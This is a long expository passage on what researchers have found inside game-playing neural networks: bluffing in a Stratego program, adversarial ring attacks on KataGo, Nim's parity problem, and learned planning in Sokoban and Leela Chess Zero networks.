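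The agent was a small transformer, the type of network that language models use. With its weights fixed after training, it often began with a move that fitted one rule and switched to the other rule if the game rejected the move. For example, it put a triangle in bucket 2 and, when the game rejected that, put a triangle in bucket 3. This strategy is sensible because one informative move is enough to identify the rule.

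To look inside the agent, the researchers trained a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites activity as a list of features, most of them zero at any moment, and then reconstructs the original activity from the list. Its training reduced

‖ĥ − h‖² + β‖z‖₁ + α‖ℓ̂ − ℓ‖²

where h is the agent's activity, ĥ the reconstruction and z the list of features. ℓ is the list of scores that the agent gave to its possible actions, and ℓ̂ is a prediction of those scores from the features. Unlike a probe, the autoencoder does not need a named concept to begin with. The researchers matched its features to shapes and buckets afterwards.

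One feature was active when the agent began a game by putting a circle in bucket 1, which worked about half the time because it fitted only one of the rules. Another was active when the agent put a square in bucket 2, which was correct in every case examined.

The overall results were more mixed. The researchers took features that indicated their concept correctly at least 80% of the time. For each bucket, at least one such feature was active in every decision that used it. But when at least one was active, the agent was choosing that bucket only 51.3% of the time on average, because the features gave false alarms in different decisions. For shapes, at least one feature was active in 78.5% of the decisions that used the shape, and when at least one was active, the agent was choosing that shape 72.2% of the time.

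The training method also made action features easier to find, because the last term in the formula rewards features that predict the agent's actions. The chosen shape and bucket are parts of the action, so finding features for them is weaker evidence that the network represents the hidden rule. Tan and colleagues report no experiment in which they changed a feature and observed the next move. Such a test would be simple in this game. If a feature records that the game has rejected the first rule, removing that feature should make the agent go back to the rule.

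### A program that bluffs

Stratego players conceal information from each other, whereas in the hidden-rules game the agent has to discover something the game itself conceals. Each Stratego player arranges 40 pieces whose types the opponent cannot see, and tries to capture the opponent's flag. When two pieces meet, both players see what they are and at least one piece leaves the board. A player can bluff by advancing a weak piece as if it were strong.

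*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a Stratego program that learned by self-play for less than $8,000. It beat Pim Niemeijer, the game's most decorated player, with 15 wins, one loss and four draws. *Nature* published the work on 30 September 2026, according to *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (Zewe, 2026).

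Ataraxos has one network that chooses moves and estimates the result, and another that predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. Before moving, it samples possible arrangements of those pieces, plays each candidate move forward in each arrangement, and raises the probability of the moves that do well. It then picks a move at random according to the new probabilities, because an opponent could exploit a predictable player.

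Such a program may bluff because the game rewards bluffing. Suppose a defender who attacks an advancing piece gains 1 point if the piece is weak and loses 2 if it is strong, while retreating gains nothing. The defender should attack only if more than two-thirds of the advances are bluffs. Below that level, bluffing works, so self-play can teach a program to bluff without anybody programming it to deceive. Choosing the right frequency is harder in the real game. One of the researchers told Zewe that "the more you bluff, the more your opponent expects it", which makes each bluff less effective.

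Sokota and colleagues compared the program's style with that of top human players. Players observed that it used some bluffs less often than people do, but also used some that people consider far too risky. Its movements revealed less about its pieces. It often put its flag in a back corner, which people consider hard to defend, and when it was losing it stalled and harassed its opponent in ways that some found rude. It also seemed uncannily lucky, as if it always had the right piece in the right place.

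These descriptions come from people who had played or watched the program, and the comparison includes no count of its bluffs. Some of the apparent luck may have been good positioning that players noticed only when it worked. The observations also don't show how the network decides when to bluff. Researchers could measure how much its moves reveal by training one network to guess Ataraxos's hidden pieces and another to guess those of human players, then comparing their accuracy. They could study the decision to bluff by altering the program's own guesses about the opponent's pieces, which come from a separate network, and checking whether it still bluffs.

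The code and the records of the games against Niemeijer are public, so other researchers can try such tests. They would have more trouble with DeepNash, DeepMind's earlier Stratego program. When Sokota and colleagues asked for a match against it, DeepMind replied that the program's code no longer worked.

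## Unknown weaknesses in superhuman programs, 2020 to 2026

KataGo is a freely available Go program that learned by self-play and plays far better than the best professionals. In 2022 researchers used copies of it to train an opponent solely to beat KataGo. The opponent won almost every game against KataGo, but it otherwise plays so poorly that human amateurs beat it.

### How to train an attacker

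An adversarial policy is a player trained to defeat one system by finding its weaknesses. Researchers freeze the weights of that system, called the victim, and train the adversary by having it play the victim and rewarding it only for winning. If an odd move provokes a mistake, the victim will probably make the same mistake in the next game, so training reinforces the move. In self-play the opponent would also be learning, so the trick might soon stop working.

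A successful attacker proves that the victim has a weakness, but a failed one doesn't prove that it has none, because longer training or a different method might still find one.

Adam Gleave and colleagues introduced the idea in *Adversarial Policies* (2019), which they presented at a conference in 2020. Their victims were simulated humanoid robots that competed in wrestling and similar contests. Other researchers had trained these robots by self-play for at least 680 million time steps, but the robots were still clumsier than people, so they might have been easy to beat simply because they weren't very good.

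### The attack on KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues chose to attack KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. Their attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. It used an AlphaZero-style search, except that it chose KataGo's moves in simulated play using KataGo's policy network instead of its own. The attacker learned only from positions where it was the one to move, because the researchers wanted it to exploit KataGo, not imitate it.

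The attacker began with random weights and would have lost every game against a strong opponent, so the researchers first trained it against an early version of KataGo that used no search. As its results improved, they moved it to later versions and then to versions with more search.

The first attacker was trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo, and won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. Two passes in a row end the game, and under the computer rules KataGo used, stones left on the board count even if they could not have survived. KataGo passed while the attacker still had stones inside KataGo's territory, so KataGo lost the points for that territory. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and this attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

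They trained a second attacker against the patched program, and it found a different weakness that had nothing to do with passing. It also beat the original, unpatched KataGo:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 simulations, KataGo is already much stronger than any human. Ten million simulations take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. More search seems to help KataGo, but 50 games are too few to be confident about the difference between the last two rows.

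The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the attacker. A rating system gives each player a single number, so it cannot represent this circle. Anyone who had used ratings to predict the match between the attacker and KataGo would have picked the wrong winner. KataGo's record was not enough to predict the result, although prediction is the least demanding kind of understanding.

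### A ring with two liberties

The second attacker won by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. The diagram shows a simplified, invented example in the middle of a larger board. X marks KataGo's stones and O marks the attacker's.

```
. . O O O O O O O . .
. O X X X X X X X O .
. O X O O O O O X O .
O . X O . O . O X . O
. O X O O O O O X O .
. O X X X X X X X O .
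. . O O O O O O O . .
```

KataGo's ring of 20 stones has two liberties (adjacent empty points), one at its far left and one at its far right. Both are dead ends, so KataGo can't escape through them. It also can't capture the group inside the ring, because that group surrounds two separate empty points and KataGo would have to fill both at once. The attacker can therefore capture all 20 stones in two moves, even if KataGo moves first.

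In the games that Wang and colleagues examined, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before its stones were captured, often until one move before. A person can see a capture that close by counting the one or two empty points left next to the stones. AlphaGo had also overestimated its chances for several moves after Lee Sedol's move 78, but that position was difficult even for professionals.

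Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong Go player, learned the method by studying the attacker's games. Without computer help, he won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost certainly beat anyone. The method was therefore more general than a memorised sequence of moves, since a person could understand it and use it in new games.

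Other superhuman Go programs shared KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These figures are low, but the attacker loses to amateurs and would normally win no games against such programs. It was also at a disadvantage because its search still predicted KataGo's moves instead of its opponent's. Pelrine used the method to beat Leela Zero without computer assistance, and other people have used it against ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt.

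### Looking for the cause

David Wu, KataGo's main developer, suggested that the network had learned a method of counting liberties that fails on rings. KataGo's network is convolutional, so most of its layers combine information only from neighbouring points. Wu proposed that it counts by passing running totals from stone to stone, one layer at a time. In a straight chain with a liberty at each end, a stone in the middle would receive 1 from the left and 1 from the right, for a correct total of 2.

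In the diagram, a stone at the top of the ring would eventually receive a total of 2 from each direction, because each total has travelled all the way round and includes both gaps. The network would count 4 liberties instead of 2. Another lap would raise the count again, so a ring about to be captured would look safe.

Wu also thought that KataGo's training did little to favour a better method. He estimated that large rings in danger of capture occur in fewer than 0.1% of ordinary games, so a method that fails on them would still work in almost all games. Tesauro had warned in 1995 that self-play without dice may produce only a narrow range of positions, and this seems to be an example.

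Some evidence supports Wu's explanation. When he edited positions to break the ring but left the inner group surrounded, KataGo judged them correctly, which shows that the ring itself matters. Wang and colleagues compared the network's activity in two positions that differed by one stone, one with a complete ring and one with a broken ring. The activity was similar up to layer 25, but a few channels in layer 26 differed clearly. Later training on ring positions changed those channels in much the same way as breaking the ring did.

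Researchers can use this to decide where to look, but it does not show that the channels hold a count of liberties or that the count is wrong. A more direct test would copy those channels' activity from the broken ring into the complete one. If KataGo's estimate of its chances then fell, the channels would be part of the cause. Wang and colleagues report no such test, so Wu's mechanism is still a hypothesis.

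In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained a Go program with a vision transformer, whose layers can combine information from distant parts of the board without passing it between neighbours. The program won two of three games against professionals, and the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes it as "just shy of superhuman" with 32,768 simulations per move. Even with 65,536 simulations, it lost 78% of its games to an attacker that used rings, which suggests that passing totals between neighbours is not the only cause of the weakness.

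Convolution therefore can't be the whole explanation, but the lack of rings in ordinary games could still be enough to explain the weakness, because the new program had also learned by playing against itself. This is why Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, although they do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem.

### Repairing the weakness

KataGo's developers began to repair the weakness in December 2022. They started 0.08% of the program's self-play games from positions with rings of stones already on the board, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker won none of 50 games against a network from May 2023 using only 32 simulations per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of its games against the same network using 4,096 simulations per move.

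Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and tried a second one of their own. In nine rounds, they alternately trained KataGo to beat the latest attacker and trained the attacker to beat the improved KataGo. They then trained new attackers against the results:

| Defence | Attack | Program's simulations per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared ring positions, December 2023 | A "gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
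| Prepared ring positions, December 2023 | A new ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Prepared ring positions, May 2024 | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | The last attacker from those rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | An attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | The same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |

The defences made KataGo harder to beat, as the last row shows, but most of the successful attacks still used a ring, with a different size, shape or inner group. People handle these variants about equally easily, and a network that had learned to count a ring's liberties should too. KataGo had probably learned to recognise particular kinds of ring instead, which its wins against the old attacker could not have shown.

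In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly let the attacker capture two stones, apparently expecting to capture one in return. A rule against repeating an earlier position then made the recapture illegal, and a group of the attacker's stones that had seemed lost survived. The network had trained under this rule and received an input that marked the forbidden moves. Its developers could therefore be sure that the network had the information, but not that it used the information properly.

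The ring weakness came from training, judging by the rough check for learned weights. Starting a few games from different positions changed the behaviour, while the rules, reward and search stayed the same. The passing trick also depended on the scoring rules, because human players would normally agree to remove the hopeless stones.

### Nim with five, six and seven heaps

Nobody has a formula for perfect Go, so researchers had to beat KataGo to prove that it had misjudged a ring. Nim has such a formula, which let Zhou and Riis check a program's answers directly. The journal *Machine Learning* published their study in 2026, according to Queen Mary University of London. They used an AlphaZero-style program on three boards. The smallest had heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters, the next added a heap of 11, and the largest also had a heap of 13.

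The program's rating came from games against its own earlier versions. To test what the network had learned, Zhou and Riis compared the move it ranked highest with the correct moves and with moves chosen at random. They also checked whether its value estimate predicted the right winner.

| Heaps | Possible positions | Rating during training | Network's favourite move | Value estimate correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
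| 5 | 3,840 | Rose quickly | Much better than random | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | Rose more slowly | Smaller advantage over random | Over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | Levelled off after about 420 rounds | Almost the same as random | About 50% |

The 90% figure may mean little. The player to move loses only if the nim-sum is zero, which is true of just 384 of the 3,840 positions with five heaps, so a network that always predicted a win for that player would also be right 90% of the time. With seven heaps, it would be right about 94% of the time. Zhou and Riis do not mention correcting for this, so the comparison with random moves is better evidence.

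The largest board shows how little guidance the network gave. The starting heaps in binary are:

```
 1   0001
 3   0011
 5   0101
 7   0111
 9   1001
11   1011
13   1101
```

Every column contains an odd number of ones, so the nim-sum is 1111, or 15. To make it zero, a player must replace a heap h with its exclusive-or with 15, which reverses all four binary digits and gives 15 − h. Players can only remove counters, so 15 − h must be smaller than h, which requires a heap of at least 8. The winning moves are therefore 9 to 6, 11 to 4 and 13 to 2.

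The network gave nearly equal probabilities to all 49 legal moves and rated the resulting positions as about even. The search ran more than four million simulations and used 1.15% of them on one winning move, reducing 11 to 4, and 0.65% on another, reducing 13 to 2. An equal split would have given each move about 2%. The third winning move is reducing 9 to 6, but the paper wrongly lists it as 9 to 2 and so has no figure for it. An ordinary program could have solved the game by working through each of the 645,120 positions once.

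Even on the smallest board, the network was accurate in some positions and wrong in others. In the starting position, it gave a probability of 97.9% to the only winning move, which removes the heap of 9. If the first player instead takes two counters from the heap of 7, the heaps are 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, and the only winning reply is to reduce 9 to 2. The network gave 97.4% to reducing it to 1. The published percentages imply that the search tried the winning move once in its first 65,536 simulations and about nine times in more than four million, although only 2,880 positions can follow from this one.

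AlphaGo's search had found move 37 even though the policy network gave it a low probability, but here the search did not correct the network's error. The program would never reach this position when it moved first, because it opened correctly. It had learned to win from the starting position without learning the rule that makes the opening move correct.

### Why the rule is hard to learn

Zhou and Riis attribute the weakness in Nim to neural networks' difficulty in learning parity, which is whether a number of ones is odd or even. In chess, an extra queen usually helps whatever else is on the board, so a network can improve by learning one such fact at a time. In Nim, no heap is good or bad in itself, and removing a single counter can turn a win into a loss. A network that has learned part of the rule for winning therefore plays little better than one that has learned none of it.

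They tested this explanation by replacing the network with lookup tables, like the one in the tic-tac-toe example, and repeating the training with five heaps. With the tables, the program chose the right move about twice as often as it did with the network. The game, reward and search were the same, so the network was probably the main obstacle on that board.

In another test, each player could take counters only from certain heaps. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a time, and the program learned it within ten rounds of training. This fits their explanation, but the changed game is so much easier that the result is weaker evidence about parity than the tables are.

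The study also has limits as a test of AlphaZero's method. The network was small, it used only 50 to 100 simulations per move in training, and it treated the order of the heaps as if it mattered. Zhou and Riis say they did not try to prove that AlphaZero-style programs can never master Nim.

A theoretical follow-up by Riis, *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (2024), proposes several ways round the problem. One is to show the network the previous position as well as the current one. Suppose a player leaves heaps of 1, 4 and 5, whose nim-sum is zero, and the opponent reduces the 5 to 3. The new nim-sum depends only on the heap that changed:

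5 ⊕ 3 = 6

where ⊕ is the exclusive-or. The player can then reduce the heap of 4 to 4 ⊕ 6 = 2, which makes the nim-sum zero again. The network no longer has to combine all the heaps to find the nim-sum. In results shown on Queen Mary University of London's *NIM* page, a network that saw only the current position stayed near chance, while one that saw both could learn this reply.

But the shortcut works only if the previous nim-sum was zero, so it doesn't help with the first move of a game or after the program's own mistakes. A program that relied on it could win many games without having learned the full rule.

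### What a winning record left out

Professionals and amateurs had used KataGo to practise and analyse their games since 2019. Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited either of its weaknesses before their attack. Those games were good evidence that KataGo was strong, but they contained very few large rings in danger of capture. Its developers knew the rules, the training method and the results, but could still reasonably have assumed that such a strong program could count the liberties of any group.

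In five-heap Nim, the program's rating rose quickly even though its network gave nearly all its probability to a losing move in a position one turn from the start. The rating compared the program with earlier versions of itself, which may have had the same weaknesses.

Strong chess programs have weaknesses too. Zhou and Riis tested Leela Chess Zero, an open program modelled on AlphaZero, on a position, taken from one of its games, in which White could force checkmate in five moves. Leela had not found the checkmate after searching a million positions, although Zhou and Riis say a conventional chess program would typically find it almost at once.

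One reply is that human experts have blind spots too. Backgammon players preferred an inferior opening move for 30 years until TD-Gammon's analysis changed their minds, and nobody concluded that they did not understand backgammon. The test was also harsher than any that people face. Researchers cannot stop a grandmaster from learning, play thousands of games against them and keep whatever works. If they could, they might well find a trick that beats the grandmaster every time.

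This is a good reason not to conclude from the ring that KataGo understands nothing about Go. But a player's strength still does not show how well it knows the game, because a grandmaster's results would not reveal the grandmaster's blind spots either. KataGo also differs from human players. Wang and colleagues report that it makes mistakes a human would avoid. Tseng and colleagues note that people can easily teach a novice to defend against the ring, whereas KataGo trained on many examples and still lost to new versions of it.

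## Planning found inside trained networks, 2019 to 2026

KataGo and AlphaZero calculate ahead by running a search that their developers wrote. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) described a network that had no search but still played as if it were planning. Its designers at DeepMind had not given it the rules of the game or any component for predicting the results of its actions. They called its success "perhaps surprising" because the game seemed to require explicit planning.

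The game was Sokoban, in which the player walks around a small warehouse and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push, such as into a corner, can make a level impossible to solve. The researchers trained the network on 900,000 computer-generated levels and tested it on other levels.

### A network that behaved as if it planned

The network stores a grid of numbers, with several for each square of the board. Three layers update the grid, each calculating a square's new numbers mainly from those of the squares around it. The network runs through the three layers three times before each move and keeps the grid for the next move, so it can work on a problem over several moves. The designers did not specify what it should store in the grid.

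After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99% of the test levels, while a rival network with a built-in structure for imagining future positions solved 84%. The new network had trained on levels with four boxes, but its success rate fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven. Forcing it to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level improved its results on a harder set of levels by about 5%. A simpler network with a memory did not improve with the same delay.

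Guez and colleagues judged planning by whether a system could handle new layouts, learn from fairly few examples and make good use of extra time. Their network did all three. They also asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that imitated a planner almost perfectly. Someone who only wants a strong player doesn't need to exclude it. But a large collection of good habits might also produce the behaviour they looked for, if the network needed a few steps to work out which habit applied.

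*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that six steps of waiting raised the success rate by 4.7%, and that the benefit shrank slightly after 16 steps. On the levels where waiting helped, when the agent did not wait, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early. The benefit did not depend on how many positions a standard search algorithm would have to examine, so if the network was searching, it was searching in some other way.

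### Reading the plan and changing it

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked inside a network of the same design. They counted an agent as planning if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

They began with linear probes, as McGrath and colleagues had with AlphaZero, but used them to look for information about the agent's future moves. For each square, one probe predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, or that the agent would never do so again. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. Each probe used only the 32 numbers that one layer held for that square. The probes did far better than similar ones trained on the picture of the board, so the network had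 computed something about its own future moves.

The probes' outputs across the whole board usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and these routes changed as the network computed. In one level, the first route led straight to a target but could not work, and a longer one then replaced it. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, the routes predicted its later actions more accurately.

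To test whether the network used these routes, Bush and colleagues edited them. A probe has a direction w for each of its possible answers, and the edit adds that direction to the activity g at one square:

g′ = g + w

Suppose the direction for "right" is (1, 0) and the direction for "down" is (0, 1). If the activity is (0.2, 0.9), the probe outputs "down". Adding the direction for "right" changes the activity to (1.2, 0.9), and the probe then outputs "right".

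The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long path to the boxes, and another 200 in which it could push a box to its target by a short or a long route. Without edits, the agent chose the short route. The researchers then edited the agent's internal activations to mark squares on the short route as "never" and the first square of the long route with a direction of movement. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the edits with random vectors of similar size.

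| Layer edited | Agent walked the long way | With random directions | Agent pushed the box the long way | With random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These results show that the activity affects what the agent does over many moves. They are weaker evidence about how it plans, because the researchers rewrote "never" on the short route at every step. This is a little like building a wall across the route, and an agent with no plan might also turn away from a wall. But the edit marked only the first square of the long route, and in the examples Bush and colleagues show, the network filled in the rest.

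The researchers also followed the network through the first 50 million steps of training. It began to benefit reliably from extra time only once the probes could read its routes well. This fits their explanation, although both could have improved simply because the network was getting better at Sokoban.

### Channels that store paths

A probe can detect a plan without showing how the network made it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried to explain that process from the network's weights. They inspected all 96 channels by hand, 32 in each of three layers. They often did not need a probe, because single channels stored the plan. For example, one channel was active on the squares from which a box would later move right.

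They called 59 channels the *path channels*. Of these, 20 were for the movement of boxes, ten were for the movement of the agent, and 29 combined several directions. Eight other channels picked out the next move, eight mostly marked the targets, and 21 had no meaning they could identify.

To test the labels, the researchers erased what a group of channels had stored from earlier steps but let the network recalculate those channels from the current screen. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so group size alone does not explain the difference.

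Editing the box and agent channels changed the agent's next move as intended in 88.1% of cases. Edits based on probes succeeded in 82.5% of cases for boxes and 20.7% for the agent. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the gap to probes also giving weight to channels that merely tend to be active at the same time as the plan.

The network extends its paths with *kernels*, small grids of weights that it applies in the same way at every square. A much simplified version for one row of squares is

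R_new(x) = R(x) + k · R(x − 1) + k · R(x + 1)

where R(x) is the activity at square x of the channel for pushing a box right. The second term extends a path forwards, because a box pushed right from square x − 1 arrives at x and can continue. The third extends it backwards, because a box that is to leave x + 1 must first get there.

Suppose k is 0.5, a box stands on square 1 and the target is square 6. The network starts with activity of 1 on the box's own square and on square 5, from which a push right reaches the target:

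| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After one update | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| After two updates | 1.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 |

After two updates, the paths from the box and the target have met at square 3. If square 3 were a wall with an activity of −2, the same rule would subtract 1 from each neighbour, which is how it can also erase a path that leads nowhere.

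The real network has separate kernels for going forwards and backwards, and weaker ones for turning corners. It also has connections that let the strongest of the four directions on each square suppress the others. When two routes to a target were equally good, one became slightly stronger and soon eliminated the other. After the researchers removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

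### One level from first plan to final path

Taufeeque and colleagues followed this process in a level of 20 × 20 squares with a misleading branch. The simplified sketch below shows only the squares the box might cross. B is the box, T is the target, and # and 3 are walls.

```
            #
  3 . . . . 2
            .
  B . . . . 1
            .
            .
            T
```

The first plan grows from both ends. One path extends right from the box, and another extends up from the target, on squares from which the box would have to move down. The second path reaches the junction at 1, where it can continue up or turn left towards the box.

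The path continues straight where it can, because the kernels for straight lines have larger weights than those for corners. It goes up to point 2, where it meets a wall and turns. It then continues until it hits another wall at point 3, where the channel becomes strongly negative.

The negative activity then spreads back along the path from 3 through 2 to 1. It weakens the upward branch enough for the other direction at the junction to take over. The path now grows left from 1 and meets the one coming from the box. In the final plan, the agent pushes the box right as far as the junction and then down to the target.

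The researchers checked this by forcing the activity at the walls near 3 to be positive. The network no longer abandoned the bad branch, and its final plan ran through a wall. They repeated the test on cases from 512 levels in which part of a plan had suddenly weakened beside a negative square. The edit prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases for channels that store distant moves, but in only 48.9% for channels that store the next ten or so moves. The researchers think negative activity in the second group often has other causes, such as competition between directions.

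### Failures the account predicts

Under the simplified rule, a path's first trace has a strength of 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, when it arrives ten squares away, so a long path may fade before its two ends meet. The real network's plans faded in this way after 10 to 15 squares. It solved the level with the misleading branch at 20 × 20 squares but not at 30 × 30 or 40 × 40. It had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, where paths are shorter.

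Researchers already knew that the network failed on some large levels, so explaining this afterwards was not a demanding test. Repairing it was a better one. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that update and maintain the plan by 1.2, and the network then solved the same level at 40 × 40. In the simplified rule, this would make the trace at ten squares about six times as strong. (The main text of their paper gives the factor as 1.4, but an appendix shows the plan stuck in a loop at that setting.)

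The network's own output stage works only on boards of the size used in training, so for larger boards the researchers replaced it with a small probe that agreed with the original on 77.9% of moves. Some mistakes on the larger boards may have come from the probe.

A second, less obvious prediction is that a long route with a head start should beat a short one. The agent lost 0.1 points for each step in training, so it should prefer short routes, but no path channel records a route's length. The prediction assumes that short routes normally win because their ends meet sooner.

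The researchers tested this by writing two unfinished routes into the network, one 13 squares long and the other seven, each with two squares missing. The network chose the longer one. When the long route was missing three squares and the short one two, it chose the short one. These results are good evidence for the account, because knowing the reward or watching ordinary games would not lead anyone to expect the network to choose the longer route.

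The account does not predict every mistake. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another, and returns to the first. Taufeeque and colleagues cannot say how it decides when to switch. Moving the agent or an obstacle by one square can also change its plan for no apparent reason.

### Activation patching

Nobody has described a chess network in this much detail. Researchers have mainly used *activation patching* to find out which parts of a chess network matter for a move. In this method, they copy internal activity from one run of a network into another. The team that studied the maze-solving mouse had also used it.

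Suppose White can sacrifice a knight on g6. Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h3. Patching tests whether the network's choice of the knight move depends on what will happen on h3:

1. Run the network on the position and record its output. It gives the knight move a probability of 80%.
2. Add a black bishop that guards h3, so the checkmate no longer works. Run the network again and save its activity. The knight move now gets 10%.
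3. Return to the original position and run the network once more, but in one layer replace the activity at h3 with the saved activity. The knight move falls to 30%.

Researchers measure the effect as the fall in log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). Here the log-odds fall by 2.23, from 1.39 to −0.85. If they patch a distant corner instead and the probability becomes 79%, the log-odds fall by only 0.06. Such a difference means that the network's choice of its first move depends on a square where nothing will happen until the third move, counting both players' moves.

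The saved activity comes from a real run, so it is less artificial than a blurred screen or an invented number, but the mixture of the two runs might never occur naturally.

### Future moves in Leela

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner and colleagues applied patching to Leela Chess Zero's network, without the search that Leela normally runs around it. The network is a transformer with 15 layers, each with 768 numbers for every square of the board. It takes a position as input and directly outputs a probability for each move.

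AlphaZero's network contained information about checkmate threats on the next move. Jenner and colleagues looked for information about moves further ahead in Leela. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek later repeated their analysis in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025, revised 2026). They report that Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles with one best line that was hard to judge without considering future moves, and kept those that Leela solved. In the repeated analysis, these criteria gave 23,601 positions.

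For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to the board, such as adding or removing a piece. They chose changes that greatly affected Leela's answer but barely affected a weaker network's, because a change that a simple rule of thumb could pick up would probably have affected both. They then patched one square at a time. The squares where the first and third moves would land had unusually large effects on the choice of the first move.

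Some parts of the network, called attention heads, carry information from the third move's square to the first move's. Each head has a table of 4,096 entries that controls how much information passes from any square to any other. In one head, blocking only the entry linking these two squares noticeably reduced the probability of the correct move.

Finally, they trained a probe to predict the third move from the network's activity. It scored pairs of squares with

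score(a, b) = x_aᵀ W x_b

where x_a is the activity at square a, x_b that at square b, and W a table of numbers that the probe learns. The probe first predicted where the third move would land, then which square the piece would come from. In the repetition, it was right for up to 90% of the solved puzzles.

Together, these results are good evidence that Leela's network uses information about future moves. They come from puzzles chosen to require this, so they do not show how often it happens in ordinary positions. Filtering the puzzles with a weaker network may also have left in some that can be solved with rules of thumb only a strong network learns. The experiments follow only the correct line, so they do not show that the network compares it with alternatives, as a search would. Bush and colleagues also describe the result as look-ahead and note that the experiments did not test a wider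 capacity to plan.

### Solutions that the network drops

Sandmann and colleagues asked whether the network plays the moves it computes. They used the logit lens, which shows what a network would output if it stopped at an earlier layer. They switched off the later layers' contributions and passed the result to the ordinary output stage.

Playing strength rose with depth in the network. In a tournament between the layers, the readout after the second-to-last layer was rated 1,670 and the full network 2,268. But the top-ranked move could change several times between layers. In one puzzle, the correct knight sacrifice first took the lead in the middle layers, then fell behind a queen check and later a quiet rook move, before finishing first with a probability of about 88%.

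In other puzzles, the network abandoned the correct move and did not return to it. Sandmann and colleagues call these *forgotten puzzles*. They collected 8,648 using the same criteria as for the solved puzzles, but also required the network to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier ones had been played. This ensured that the network could at least finish the solution. In 45.6% of the forgotten puzzles, the abandoned line ended in checkmate.

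They considered whether the early answers were lucky, since about three-quarters of the correct moves were checks and a layer merely biased towards checks would find many of them. They therefore repeated Jenner's tests on the forgotten puzzles and found much the same pattern. The third move's square mattered, and the probe predicted that move with up to 79% accuracy.

In some puzzles, patching showed look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first at the second-to-last layer. Blocking the one attention entry removed the correct move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, which is a large effect for changing a single number. In the other 70% or so, the move stayed first, so the information may have travelled by other routes or the network may have had other reasons to prefer the move.

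Of the puzzles with forgotten moves, 87.3% involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network replaced the solution with a quiet move. In 97% of cases, the network's value estimate was higher for the correct move than for the one it chose.

To measure the preference for safe play, Sandmann and colleagues used scores from an old version of Stockfish, such as one for the safety of the king. For each layer, they calculated the average change in a score over all legal moves:

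Δc = Σ π(m) · (c after move m − c before)

where π(m) is the probability that the layer gives to the move. For example, if a layer gives 70% to a move that raises king safety by 10 and 30% to one that lowers it by 20, the average is 7 − 6 = 1. Late layers increasingly favoured moves that protected their own king and reduced the opponent's threats, whereas earlier layers had favoured attack.

They then pushed the network's activity in the opposite direction. The best result came from reducing its response to the opponent's threats just before the last layer, which led it to solve 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles, or about 6,200.

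On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the share solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. The network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. Random changes helped much less.

This is causal evidence that a preference for safety affects the network's answers, but it does not show that the change only restored solutions the network had already found. In the general set, the changed network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. The published percentages imply that these made up nearly half of the 519. Puzzles reward attacking play, so a more aggressive network should do better even on puzzles where it had not found and then dropped the solution.

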